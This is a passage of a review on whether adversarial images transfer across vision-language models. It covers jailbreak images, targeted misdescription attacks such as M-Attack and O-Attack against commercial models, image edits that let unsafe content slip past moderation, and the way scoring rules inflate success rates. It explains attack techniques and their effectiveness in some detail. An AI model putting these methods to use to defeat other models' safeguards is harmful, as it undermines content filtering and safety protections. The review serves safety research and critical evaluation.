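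They first attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Every image jailbroke its own surrogate in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had undergone safety training. But the images did not transfer to any other VLM, even when the surrogate and victim had the same vision encoder or the same language model. Changing the dataset or starting image made no difference.

Among image classifiers, Liu and colleagues had found that untargeted images made on four networks transferred almost perfectly to a fifth. To try to get transfer between VLMs, Schaeffer and colleagues made one image against each of three ensembles of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight members, again on requests outside the training data, but failed on every VLM outside the ensemble. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one and reached the same loss. Continuing to optimize the images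 long after all eight models were jailbroken did not produce transfer.

Schaeffer and colleagues described a stark contrast with image classifiers. The contrast is real, but comparing jailbreaks with untargeted attacks on classifiers exaggerates it. A jailbreak is more like a targeted attack because it raises the probability of particular answers, and Liu and colleagues' targeted ensemble images produced the intended label on the fifth network less than half the time. The jailbreak images still did much worse, with no successful transfers from three ensembles of eight models.

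The usual explanations for a null result, such as a weak attack, don't fit here. The attack succeeded against every surrogate model. The perturbations had no size limit, so they can't have been too faint. The Prismatic VLMs had no safety training of their own, and some were built on language models that had none, so the target models weren't especially well defended either.

Prismatic models can still be vulnerable to transferred text attacks. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, tested such attacks on 16 of these models, without any image. They optimized a GCG string against two VLMs at a time and tried it on the other 14. A single string could succeed 100% of the time on some victims and 0% on others. The images never reached such a high success rate when transferred.

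However, the image experiments could easily have missed a small effect. VLMs choose their words partly at random, and Schaeffer and colleagues saw success rates fluctuate by about ten points even without an adversarial image. They might not have noticed if an image had raised another model's rate by five points. Their abstract's phrase "little-to-no transfer" is therefore more accurate than "no transfer".

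They did find some transfer between near-identical models, such as successive training checkpoints of one VLM. In their review of earlier work, they disputed Niu and colleagues' claim of jailbreak transfer and listed an attack by Luo and colleagues as working across prompts but not across models.

### Early-fusion models

All the successful surrogates so far had a separate vision encoder. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) tested Chameleon, an early-fusion model without one. Chameleon rounds image regions to tokens, which blocks the gradient an attack needs, so they trained a small network to approximate the rounding and used this "tokenizer shortcut" during the attack. One version of the shortcut produces a mixture of tokens, and the other directly produces the vectors that the rest of the model takes as input.

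One study optimized universal images on Chameleon-7B for 500 steps, without a perturbation budget, and tested them on 80 harmful requests not used in the optimization. It tested transfer to Chameleon-30B, a larger model from the same family, and to LLaVA-1.6, which has a separate encoder. The table gives the share of requests that led to an unsafe answer, for attacks optimized on ten other requests.

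| Attack made on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Image, vector shortcut | 72.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Image, token shortcut | 53.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| GCG string | 50.0% | 6.3% | 41.3% |

The rise from 8.8% to 10.0% on LLaVA-1.6 is one extra unsafe answer out of 80 requests. Images optimized on one request, on twenty, or separately for each test request gave exactly the same rates on both victim models.

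Half of these failures are weak evidence against transfer. The 72.5% and 53.8% success rates were measured with the shortcut switched on, but Chameleon normally runs without it. In a separate white-box test with one image per request, images made with the vector shortcut succeeded 70.0% of the time with it on and 0.0% with it off. Since these images failed on the unmodified surrogate, there was little reason to expect them to work on another model. Images made with the token shortcut also failed to transfer, and they are a fairer test because they still succeeded 47.5% of the time on the unmodified Chameleon-7B.

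Chameleon-30B was also hard to attack. It refused 98.8% of the requests without any attack, and Rando and colleagues noted that Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too. LLaVA-1.6 had a higher baseline and was vulnerable to the best GCG string, so the failed image transfer to it is stronger evidence. But the text attack was inconsistent. Its success rate on LLaVA-1.6 was 21.3% when the researchers optimized the string on one request, 41.3% with ten and 7.5% with twenty, which is below the baseline. With one surrogate and two victims, this study is much smaller than that of Schaeffer and colleagues, but it extends the finding to a different kind of VLM.

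### What the researchers did not claim

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote, "we do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist", and said they intended to show that their serious efforts had been largely unsuccessful. They had too little computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they acknowledged that optimizing the images differently might have changed their findings significantly. Rando and colleagues called transfer an open problem and suggested regularizing the optimization by adding constraints that discourage overfitting.

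This caution is justified, because the four studies covered a narrow range of attacks. Every optimized image in their transfer tests came from an end-to-end attack. Bailey and colleagues informally tried to move an image's vector towards that of a text prompt, but they could not get it close enough to meaningfully affect the model's behaviour. None of the studies tested whether an encoder attack would transfer, although Dong and colleagues had already found that an encoder attack fooled Bard more than twice as often as an end-to-end attack. They tested image description, so their result does not show that an encoder attack would have produced a transferable jailbreak, but it was a good reason to test one. The method that Schaeffer and colleagues describe also does not include anything like the random image transformations that had helped classifier attacks transfer.

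Another gap is that the four studies tested only one commercial model, GPT-4V. Chen and colleagues attacked it with images made on a single small surrogate. Schaeffer and colleagues used large ensembles, but only against open models.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) agrees that earlier gradient-based jailbreaks transfer poorly, but reports strong transfer with a different method. That method transforms and regularizes the image during optimization, and aims for the meaning of an answer instead of its exact words.

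## Later attacks reported to work on leading commercial models

Many papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that adversarial images do transfer to the leading commercial models, and that earlier attacks failed because they were poorly designed. In the subtitle of *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) claim a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warned in *One Attack to Fool Them All* that testing models with attacks that transfer poorly could greatly understate the danger.

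Nearly all of these results come from a different task than the failed jailbreaks, one that doesn't require the victim model to break a rule, so they don't directly contradict those failures. The attacker picks a photograph to alter, such as one of a cat, and a second as the target, such as one of a fire engine. The victim is given the altered cat picture with the prompt "Describe this image", and the attack succeeds if it describes something like a fire engine. Zhao and colleagues had the same goal in 2023, but transfer alone barely moved LLaVA's answers towards the target.

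To score an attack, the researchers have the victim model describe both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above a threshold counts as a success. Some papers use a threshold of 0.3 and others use 0.5, which is much stricter.

The table gives the main results for four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. M-Attack is from Li and colleagues, and O-Attack is from Nie and colleagues. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FOA-Attack, and *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces VISTA. One of VISTA's two versions queries the victim model while making the image.

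| Attack | Images | Threshold | Highest rate on a commercial model | Lowest rate on a commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 100 | 0.3 | 95% (GPT-4o and GPT-4.5) | 29% (Claude 3.5) |
| FOA-Attack | 1,000 | 0.5 | 77.3% (GPT-4.1) | 11.9% (Claude 3.5) |
| O-Attack | 1,000 | 0.5 | 85.7% (Grok 4.3) | 62.3% (MiMo V2.5) |
| VISTA, no queries to the victim | 100 | 0.3 | 93% (GPT-5) | 64% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
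| VISTA, with queries to the victim | 100 | 0.3 | 97% (GPT-5) | 70% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

The O-Attack row gives the attack's average success rate, 77.1%, on the ten models that Nie and colleagues class as frontier commercial models. They also tested 14 other widely used models. The lowest success rate among all 24 was 49.2%, on Seed 2.0.

The papers' main tables do not include a success rate for unaltered pictures, but the results of failed attacks give a rough upper limit. In the O-Attack tests, an older method called COA succeeded only 0.6% of the time on the ten commercial models. Chance matches between a cat picture and a random target must therefore be rare, so rates of 60% or 80% are strong evidence that targeted images can transfer. Those rates are also far above the 0% to 4% that Liu and colleagues found in 2016 for targeted images made on a single classifier.

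### Four changes to the attack

Li and colleagues began by examining failed images from three earlier methods, including one by Zhao and colleagues and one by Dong and colleagues. The perturbations looked like even noise, with few recognizable details of the target. The attacked models' answers were often vague, describing the picture as blurry or abstract. Such answers made up 6% to 29% of the failures on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0. Li and colleagues concluded that the perturbations affected the models but carried too little detail for them to identify the target.

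Their main remedy was random cropping. At each of 300 steps, M-Attack cuts out a random part of the altered picture, covering between half and all of it, and enlarges the part to full size. It then moves the vector of this crop towards the vector of the target picture, or of a random crop of the target:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\,c'}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|S|}\sum_{E \in S} \cos\big(E(c(x+\delta)),\, E(c'(y))\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

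Here x is the cat, y is the fire engine, S is a set of surrogate encoders, and c and c′ are the random crops. With one encoder and no cropping, this is the ordinary encoder attack.

Cropping is meant to prevent overfitting to exact pixel positions. If the picture never moves, the optimizer can find a pattern that works only with every pixel in place. Each step uses a new crop, which shifts and enlarges the pattern, so the changes that keep helping are mostly those that resemble parts of a fire engine wherever the crop falls. The experiments support this explanation. Without cropping, the altered images came closest to the target on the surrogates but transferred worst. Rotating or shifting the picture during optimization, which also cuts off parts of it, worked fairly well, but changing its colours did not.

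The crops cannot be too small, however. When Li and colleagues used crops covering only 10% to 40% of the picture, M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 26% to zero on Claude 3.5. (The 29% in the table comes from a step size that they chose separately for Claude.)

The second change is to use an ensemble of different CLIP-type encoders, so that the perturbation cannot rely on the quirks of one. Dong and colleagues had already used three encoders against Bard, so the idea was not new. M-Attack's three are all versions of CLIP, but they differ in size, training data and the size of the patches into which they divide the picture. Li and colleagues removed each encoder in turn and retested the attack on 100 images:

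| Encoders used | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without the large CLIP (14-pixel patches) | 66% | 39% | 17% |
| Without the CLIP with 16-pixel patches | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without the CLIP with 32-pixel patches | 91% | 81% | 3% |

Which encoder matters most depends on the model being attacked. Removing the large CLIP halves the success rate on Gemini, but removing the one with 32-pixel patches slightly raises it. On Claude, the 32-pixel encoder accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. Li and colleagues suggested that small patches supply fine detail while large ones supply overall structure, and that Claude depends more on structure. This is a reasonable guess from the table, but they could not check it by examining Claude's encoder.

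A third change is to match local features as well as the whole picture. A CLIP transformer produces one summary vector for the image and one vector for each patch, and most earlier attacks used only the summary. The summary can match a fire engine's even when the picture has no clear wheels, ladder or windows, which would explain some of the vague answers. FOA-Attack therefore groups the patch vectors of each picture into a few clusters and matches the clusters too. For each encoder, it minimizes

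$$1 - \cos(a, b) \;+\; \eta \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\,\big(1 - \cos(a_i, b_j)\big)$$

where a and b are the summary vectors of the altered and target pictures, and a_i and b_j are the centres of their clusters. The number π_ij is the share of cluster i that the method pairs with cluster j, chosen to make the total mismatch small. A cluster for the cat's face might pair mainly with one for the fire engine's windscreen, even though the two are in different parts of their pictures. The weight η is 0.2, so the summary still counts for more. FOA-Attack also gives less weight to encoders whose loss is falling quickly, to stop the easiest encoder from dominating.

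The benefit of local matching is less certain than that of cropping. When Jia and colleagues removed the local matching term in a test on 100 images, the success rate fell from 81% to 76% on GPT-4o and from 16% to 12% on Claude 3.5, a difference of five images and four images respectively.

The fourth change is to define the target by its meaning instead of by exact words. Bailey and colleagues tried to make BLIP-2 output one exact sentence and never succeeded. An attack that aims an image at the vector of a fire engine can succeed whether the model outputs "a red emergency vehicle" or "a fire truck on a street". Zhao and colleagues had already targeted meaning in 2023, and they found that a picture made a better target than a sentence. O-Attack uses both, moving the altered picture's vector towards the target picture and its captions, and away from captions of the original. Without the captions,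 its average success rate on six commercial models fell from 81.4% to 64.2%.

### More variety from the same encoders

O-Attack uses the same three encoders as M-Attack and FOA-Attack, so better surrogates cannot explain its higher rates. It differs in how it uses them. Earlier attacks took vectors only from an encoder's final layer, where CLIP's training aligns images with captions. Nie and colleagues compared layers using centered kernel alignment, which is high when two layers place the same pictures in similar positions relative to one another. Some of the layers just before the last matched images with text at least as well as the final layer did, and some more closely resembled the layers of a victim model, InternVL-3.5.

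O-Attack therefore averages the similarity to the target over several late layers: the last 15 of the large CLIP's image encoder and the last four of each smaller one. It also switches off random parts of the encoders at each step, slightly more of them as the attack proceeds, which has a similar purpose to random cropping. Finally, it looks for a perturbation that works about equally well everywhere:

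$$\min_{\delta}\; -\mu(\delta) + \lambda\,\sigma^2(\delta)$$

Here μ is the mean similarity to the target across the encoders and crops, and σ² is the variance. A perturbation that scores 0.9 on one encoder and 0.3 on another has the same mean as one that scores 0.6 on both, but the variance term favours the second. O-Attack adds a matching pair of terms for the captions.

The random switching appears to help. Without it, the average success rate on the six commercial models fell from 81.4% to 71.2%, and every model showed a drop. In the full test on ten commercial models, O-Attack averaged 77.1%, compared with 44.0% for FOA-Attack and 65.5% for M-Attack-V2, a revised M-Attack that uses four encoders.

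### Were the earlier attacks so weak?

The claim that earlier attacks were poorly built depends on how well the newer papers reran them, and two of those papers report very different results for the same attack. Li and colleagues reran the encoder attack of Zhao and colleagues on 100 images, with the large CLIP as its only surrogate, and it succeeded for 2% of them on GPT-4o and 1% on Gemini 2.0. Jia and colleagues ran it on 1,000 images with the same encoder, budget and threshold of 0.3, and it succeeded for 69.9% on GPT-4o and 55.8% on Gemini 2.0.

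Sampling error cannot explain a gap between 2% and 70%, so the two teams must have implemented or scored the attack differently. If Jia and colleagues are right, a simple attack from 2023 already transfers well to GPT-4o with a better encoder. The encoder would then account for much of the improvement, and M-Attack's 86.8% on 1,000 images would be a much smaller advance than its paper suggests. Even by Jia and colleagues' figures, the old attack succeeded only 3.5% of the time on Claude 3.5.

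AnyAttack, from 2024, uses a network trained on LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, to generate the perturbation for any target, so the attacker does not have to solve a new optimization problem for every picture. In the M-Attack paper's test on 1,000 images, with a threshold of 0.3, AnyAttack succeeded 41.9% of the time on GPT-4o, 31.4% on Gemini 2.0 and 21.1% on Claude 3.5, the last slightly better than M-Attack's 19.4%. With the threshold at 0.5, Jia and colleagues measured only 8.2% for AnyAttack on GPT-4o, and Nie and colleagues found an average of 2.1% on their ten newer models. All these measurements come from researchers promoting rival methods, who have little reason to tune AnyAttack carefully.

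Nie and colleagues also describe the X-Transfer attack as relying on stronger image transformations and ensembles, but they leave it out of their main comparison.

### Weighing the high success rates

The M-Attack paper's subtitle claims a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, based on tests with 100 images. When Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 images, the rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 86.8%, and the rate on Claude 3.5 fell to 19.4%. They did not report larger tests of GPT-4.5 or o1. The result on GPT-4o is still strong, but the subtitle overstates it.

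Until 2026, the Claude models were the main exception. FOA-Attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but only 15.8% of the time on Claude 3.7. Jia and colleagues also tested 100 images on commercial models that reason at length before answering, and FOA-Attack succeeded on 81% of them with o3 but only 16% with the reasoning version of Claude 3.7. Reasoning gave little protection. Both research teams suggested that the reason may be that models reason only in text, while the part that processes images stays much the same. O-Attack's 81.6% success rate on Claude 4.6 is the best evidence that the Claude models are no longer an exception.

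The attacks' success also depends on the perturbation budget. When Li and colleagues halved the budget from 16/255 to 8/255, M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% to 82% on GPT-4o, from 78% to 46% on Gemini 2.0, and from 29% to 5% on Claude 3.5. At 4/255, the rate was 26% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude 3.5. O-Attack is less sensitive to the budget, but the same halving still reduced its average success rate on six commercial models from 81.4% to 47.7%, and its rate on one of them, Kimi K2.5, from 79.7% to 25%. The earliest studies of matching models used only 2/255, so part of the apparent progress since then comes from allowing larger changes.

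FOA-Attack's results include second attempts. The attack first groups each picture's patch vectors into three clusters and, if that fails, tries again with five. On 100 images, its success rate on GPT-4o was 76% with one attempt, 81% with two and 84% with four. M-Attack got 73% in the same test, so the second attempt accounts for five points of FOA-Attack's eight-point lead. If the researchers judged failure by the victim model's answers, the retries gave the attack information about the victim that a pure transfer attack does not have.

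VISTA's 97% success rate on GPT-5 comes from a version that queries GPT-5 itself 121 times per image to build the attack. This is realistic against a public chatbot, but it isn't pure transfer. VISTA hides random parts of the original picture, then asks a model to describe what remains and to answer questions that suggest the target is present. Regions where hiding something changes the answers most get a larger share of the perturbation. In the other version, the open model Qwen3-VL answers the questions instead of the model under attack, and the success rates are 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

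On GPT-5, VISTA's headline figure is only one percentage point higher than the 96% M-Attack reached in the same test without any such questions. VISTA's main improvement is on Claude, where it reached 70%, compared with 20% for FOA-Attack and 9% for M-Attack in the same paper. Nie and colleagues, however, measured 42.8% for M-Attack on Claude 4.6, with the stricter threshold. VISTA also uses eight encoders of several kinds, but these alone do not seem to explain the improvement. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy kept the encoders and removed the information from the questions, VISTA's result on Claude fell to 19%.

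VISTA's figures should be treated with caution because several match figures that Jia and colleagues had already published for older models or a different attack. In a test of reasoning models, the VISTA paper reports success rates for M-Attack of 67% on o3, 49% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 10% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jia and colleagues had published the same three figures for M-Attack on o3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7. VISTA's own rates on o3 and Gemini, 81% and 57%, are also identical to their published rates for FOA-Attack. On the three open models that both papers tested, VISTA's rates are within 1.5 points of FOA-Attack's, although the two papers used different thresholds. So many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Until someone reproduces the VISTA results, O-Attack is better evidence of transfer to recent models because it was tested on ten times as many images with a stricter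 threshold.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) builds on FOA-Attack. On 1,000 image pairs, it reports 82.1% on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 70.5% for M-Attack-V2.

### Attacks made on ordinary classifiers

Not all recent attacks on commercial VLMs use CLIP. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, made images on ordinary image classifiers and tested some of them on multimodal models. (This is a different team from the Niu and colleagues who claimed jailbreak transfer in 2024.)

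Niu, Xie and colleagues look for a perturbation that raises the surrogate's error and keeps it high when the pixels change slightly. If the error is high only in a narrow peak, a small difference between the surrogate and the victim can make the attack fail. Earlier methods looked for broad, flat areas of high error by averaging the gradient over random points near the current image, but the group argued that purely random points give an unsteady direction and lead to lower peaks. In their method, the size of each small move is still random, but its direction follows the sign of the gradient at the previous point.

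Niu, Xie and colleagues also had an easier goal than M-Attack's, since they ran only untargeted attacks on multimodal models. Their targeted attacks were between classifiers. They reported better results than earlier attacks of the same kind, but acknowledged that attacks generally remain much less effective on victim models than on surrogates. Their results support the older finding that untargeted errors can transfer, but they aren't evidence that an attacker with only a classifier can choose a commercial VLM's output.

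### Misdescription and jailbreaks

A targeted misdescription can be dangerous without being a jailbreak. Nie and colleagues showed this with UnsafeBench, a collection of images for testing content moderation. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether the images contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe images and Claude Opus 4.8 detected 65.7% when the images were unaltered. After O-Attack altered them, those rates fell to 9.1% and 1.0%. The models described some violent scenes as people walking near a wall or as a decorated kitchen.

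This is strong evidence of a practical risk, and the results for unaltered pictures provide a proper baseline. Anyone relying on these models to filter images could let through material that the models would normally catch. However, the models made these mistakes because they misread the pictures. Nobody asked them for harmful instructions, so the test does not show whether an image can make them stop refusing such requests.

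*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* makes the main recent claim of jailbreak transfer. Its method, UltraBreak, uses only one surrogate VLM to make a single image meant to work with many harmful requests. The researchers describe it as the first jailbreak to transfer across both requests and models using only one surrogate, and say it challenges the view that an attacker needs several. Like the images of Schaeffer and colleagues, UltraBreak's image does not have to resemble an ordinary photograph. It consists of an optimized patch on a blank background.

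The test used six open VLMs (three generations of Qwen, LLaVA-1.6, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V-Thinking) and three commercial models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). When one open model served as the surrogate, the other open models were the victims. The harmful requests came from three collections containing 2,680 in total.

For comparison, the researchers reran the image attack of Qi and colleagues and a later method, UMK, which optimizes an image and a text string together. They also tested FigStep's pictures of written requests on one of the three collections. They report that UltraBreak had a substantially higher average success rate on victim models than the earlier gradient-based attacks.

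An average can hide large differences between victims, a particular problem here because earlier jailbreak images worked on some models and not at all on others. The three commercial victims are also small, inexpensive models, so success on them would be weaker evidence about the companies' leading models. O-Attack provides stronger evidence for misdescription, with results on GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6.

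## How the definition and scoring of success change the result

The studies disagree partly because they define success differently. Dong and colleagues counted an attack as successful when Bard got the main object in a picture wrong, while Bailey and colleagues required the model to output one exact sentence. If the two teams had swapped criteria, both would probably have reported very different success rates from the same answers.

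### Eighteen papers in one table

In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues listed 18 earlier papers on attacking VLMs through images and marked whether each attack had transferred to other models. They marked four as transferring, four as not transferring and two as mixed. For the other eight, they found no result or statement either way. The table below groups their verdicts by the attack's goal. Papers with several goals appear under the first goal listed.

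| Goal of the attack | Transfers | Mixed | Does not transfer | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong description | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A chosen output | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| A jailbreak | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Toxic or harmful text | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Misuse of software tools | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An attack's goal only roughly predicts whether it transfers. Both attacks that aimed to cause a wrong description transferred, but most of the tested attacks that aimed for a jailbreak or an output chosen by the attacker did not. The exceptions are Zhao and colleagues' chosen-output attack and Niu and colleagues' jailbreak.

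Scoring explains much of the first exception. Zhao and colleagues' average similarity score rose with even a slight shift towards the target caption. Most of those gains would probably disappear under Bailey and colleagues' exact-sentence rule. A graded score would also have counted the small effect that Bailey and colleagues saw on BLIP-2.

Ten verdicts are too few to isolate the effect of the goal, especially since the attacks also differed in method. Zhao, Dong and their colleagues got their best transfer from encoder attacks, while Bailey, Chen and their colleagues tested end-to-end attacks.

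Schaeffer and colleagues also recorded whether each attack was universal, which for most of these papers means that one image works with many prompts. Of the ten papers with a verdict on transfer, five are marked as universal, and only one of those, by Niu and colleagues, is also marked as transferring. Three of the other five transferred. Making an image work with any request is harder than making it work only with "describe this image", which may explain some of the failures to transfer.

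A tick also doesn't show how much transferred. Gu and colleagues cite Zhao, Dong and their colleagues as evidence that transfer between large multimodal models is "still very limited", yet Schaeffer and colleagues mark both papers as transferring. Both descriptions are defensible for Bard, because the images fooled it 22% of the time, which is enough to show transfer but low enough to call limited. The tick is harder to justify for LLaVA, because the transferred images raised its similarity score by only 0.012.

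Gu and colleagues add that the fooling rate depends heavily on which victim models a study chooses. They cite research in which changing the victim models also changed the ranking of the attack methods. Two studies that score success the same way could therefore still disagree about which attack transfers best.

### Changing an answer and controlling it

An altered image can change a model's answer without producing the content the attacker wanted. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) scored these two outcomes separately. They optimized images end to end so that two, three or four small open VLMs would answer harmless questions with a chosen phrase, such as "visit www.example.com". They then used AnyAttack's network to turn each image into a perturbation within 16/255, and added each perturbation to seven photographs and screenshots. Using seven phrases and 15 test questions, they collected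 6,615 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair for the original picture and one for the altered version.

To measure disruption, a program compared the wording of the answers to the altered and unaltered pictures and counted a change if their similarity fell below 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also judged whether the answer had changed substantially. To measure delivery, the same model checked whether the answer to the altered picture contained anything related to the attacker's phrase that the other answer did not. It classified each match as the exact phrase, something of the same kind (such as "account number" for "card number"), or a fragment loosely related to the phrase's theme.

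| Model | Wording changed | Substantial change | Any related content | Exact phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.91% | 0.09% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.95% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.57% | 0.00% |
| BLIP-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In their discussion, Liu and Lao report that the attack affected 100% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's outputs and injected the target into 0.41%. The 0.41% doesn't match either delivery rate in the table and probably comes from a separate keyword check they also describe. The attack changed every answer, but by any of these measures it almost never delivered the phrase. A paper that reported only one success rate could have given 100% or nearly zero.

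Across all four models, the wording changed in 66.4% of pairs, some related content appeared in 50 pairs (0.76%), and the exact phrase appeared in two. The 66.4% average is not typical of any of the models, because the wording almost always changed for three of them and never changed for BLIP-2.

The same averaging makes larger ensembles look more effective than they were. The share of changed answers rose from 50.0% with two surrogates to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four, which Liu and Lao took as a sign that more surrogates broaden the disruption. But BLIP-2 supplied half the answers in the two-model test, a third in the three-model test and a quarter in the four-model test. If the attack always changed the other models' answers and never BLIP-2's, the rates would be 50%, 67% and 75% even if the extra surrogates didn't help.

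BLIP-2's zero is odd because Zhao and colleagues had shifted that model's answers towards a target with half the perturbation budget. Liu and Lao suggest that AnyAttack's network removed the part of the signal that would have affected BLIP-2, or that BLIP-2's design filters it out, but they did not run the experiment that would distinguish between these explanations. The test may also have been faulty. The zero is therefore poor evidence that BLIP-2 can resist such attacks in general.

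Disruption rates can include trivial changes in wording, which is why the program flagged every answer from Qwen2-VL-2B while the judge found a substantial change in only 56.2%. Every pair also compares an unaltered picture with an adversarial one, so the rates don't show how often random noise of the same strength would have changed the answer.

The strictness of the definition of delivery also affects which pictures seem vulnerable. Liu and Lao report that injections cluster on screenshots and documents, where a web address or an account number would not look out of place. In their clearest example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was asked to extract the text from a screenshot of Python code, but described a web browser and wrote out the attacker's address. The clustering appears only under the stricter definitions, however. If every related fragment counts, the percentages they give for each picture work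 out at 29 hits on the four screenshots and documents and 21 on the three photographs, or about seven per picture in both groups.

None of this measures transfer, because each of the four models was tested on images made using that model as a surrogate. The only test on another model was one manual trial with GPT-4o, using the code screenshot. GPT-4o noticed distortion in the picture, read the Python code correctly and did not mention the web address. Liu and Lao did not keep the transcript, and they call the trial suggestive rather than systematic.

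The low delivery rate may also reflect this particular attack more than attacks in general. AnyAttack's network learned from photographs and wasn't trained to carry exact phrases, and Liu and Lao think it erased many of the details. Bailey and colleagues optimized the final picture directly and got LLaVA to produce their sentence 99% of the time.

Liu and Lao argue that the 60–80% success rates common in this literature include attacks that only disrupted the model's answer, without producing the content the attacker wanted. This is a fair criticism of any study that counts every changed answer as a success, but many of the studies they have in mind measured something else, whether a model complied with harmful requests. The criticism also doesn't apply to the recent attacks on commercial models, which succeed only if the model's description resembles that of the target image. If a cat picture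 is altered to pass as a fire engine and the model describes it as a meaningless blur, the attack counts as a failure.

### The dispute over Niu and colleagues

The other exception in the 18-paper table is the only jailbreak marked as transferring, from *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024). Niu, Ren and colleagues optimized images on three versions of MiniGPT-4 together and reported that the images also jailbroke four other open VLMs, including LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Their harmful requests came from AdvBench, one of the datasets on which Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer.

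Schaeffer and colleagues are not sure why the results differ, but most of the explanations they offer concern scoring. According to them, Niu and colleagues counted an answer as a success unless it began with a phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". Under this rule, a useless answer counts as much as a harmful one. Suppose a model refuses 75 of 100 harmful requests, and an image makes it answer ten of those 75 with gibberish. The success rate rises from 25% to 35%, though the model has given no additional harmful help.

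Chen and colleagues saw this happen with Qwen-VL-Chat, which used fewer refusal phrases with some adversarial images but gave hardly any more harmful answers.

Niu and colleagues also divided successes into three kinds and emphasized their sum. The kinds were harmful content that directly answered the request, answers partly about the request and partly about the harmful content of the picture, and answers that only repeated or rephrased the request. Schaeffer and colleagues could not work out how Niu and colleagues had sorted the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues required a successful answer to be both harmful and useful, and an answer that only restated the request would not have met that standard.

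The second kind of success matters because Niu and colleagues started from pictures that already showed something harmful, such as a grenade, and paired them with related requests. A model that only described the grenade might appear to have partly complied. To separate the effect of the perturbation from that of the picture's subject, they would have needed to test the unaltered picture with the same request.

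Schaeffer and colleagues report that Niu and colleagues gave no baseline refusal rates for any of the models. The reported success rate on LLaVA was about 25%, roughly the rate Schaeffer and colleagues saw across their own VLMs without an attack. They also tested one of the published examples of transfer, in which LLaVA writes a fake news article about a political candidate. When they sent LLaVA the same request without an image, it wrote an almost identical article.

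They also raised a statistical objection. Success rates in one of the main results tables of Niu and colleagues often differ by about five points between conditions, but Schaeffer and colleagues saw rates vary by about ten points from random sampling alone. This variation depends on the number of requests, so it may not be exactly ten points in Niu and colleagues' study, but differences of five points are still weak evidence.

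The missing baselines are the most serious problem. If LLaVA answers a quarter of the requests without an adversarial image, a 25% success rate is no evidence that the image had any effect. But the comparison is approximate, because the baseline came from other models, including a later version of LLaVA, and the two teams scored answers differently. The fake news example is a single case. Schaeffer and colleagues do not report rerunning the original images against a proper control, so their critique shows that the evidence for transfer is inadequate, not that the images had no effect. Changing the tick for this paper to "unclear" would be reasonable.

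They make similar complaints about the field in general. They write that some papers report an attack success rate without explaining the calculation, use uncommon judge models, or describe their methods incorrectly, which only the code reveals. Many also test only for toxic language, which is not always harmful and may not help anyone do harm.

### The scoring rules compared

Every scoring rule in this literature errs in some direction. The table gives an example of each.

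| Rule for success | Example | What it can wrongly count | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | Niu and colleagues | Nonsense and harmless answers | Harmful answers that open with an apology |
| Exact phrase | Bailey and colleagues | Very little | Paraphrases and small rises in probability |
| Keywords | Liu and Lao | Words the picture itself invites | Paraphrases |
| Average similarity to a caption | Zhao and colleagues | Many slight shifts that never reach the target | A few complete successes among many failures |
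| Similarity above a threshold | Li and colleagues | Loose resemblances, if the threshold is low | Near misses, if it is high |
| Rank of the right caption | Lu and colleagues | A drop from first place to second | Large changes in score that leave the order intact |
| A judge model's rating | Schaeffer and colleagues | Whatever the judge misreads as harmful | Harm the judge does not recognize |

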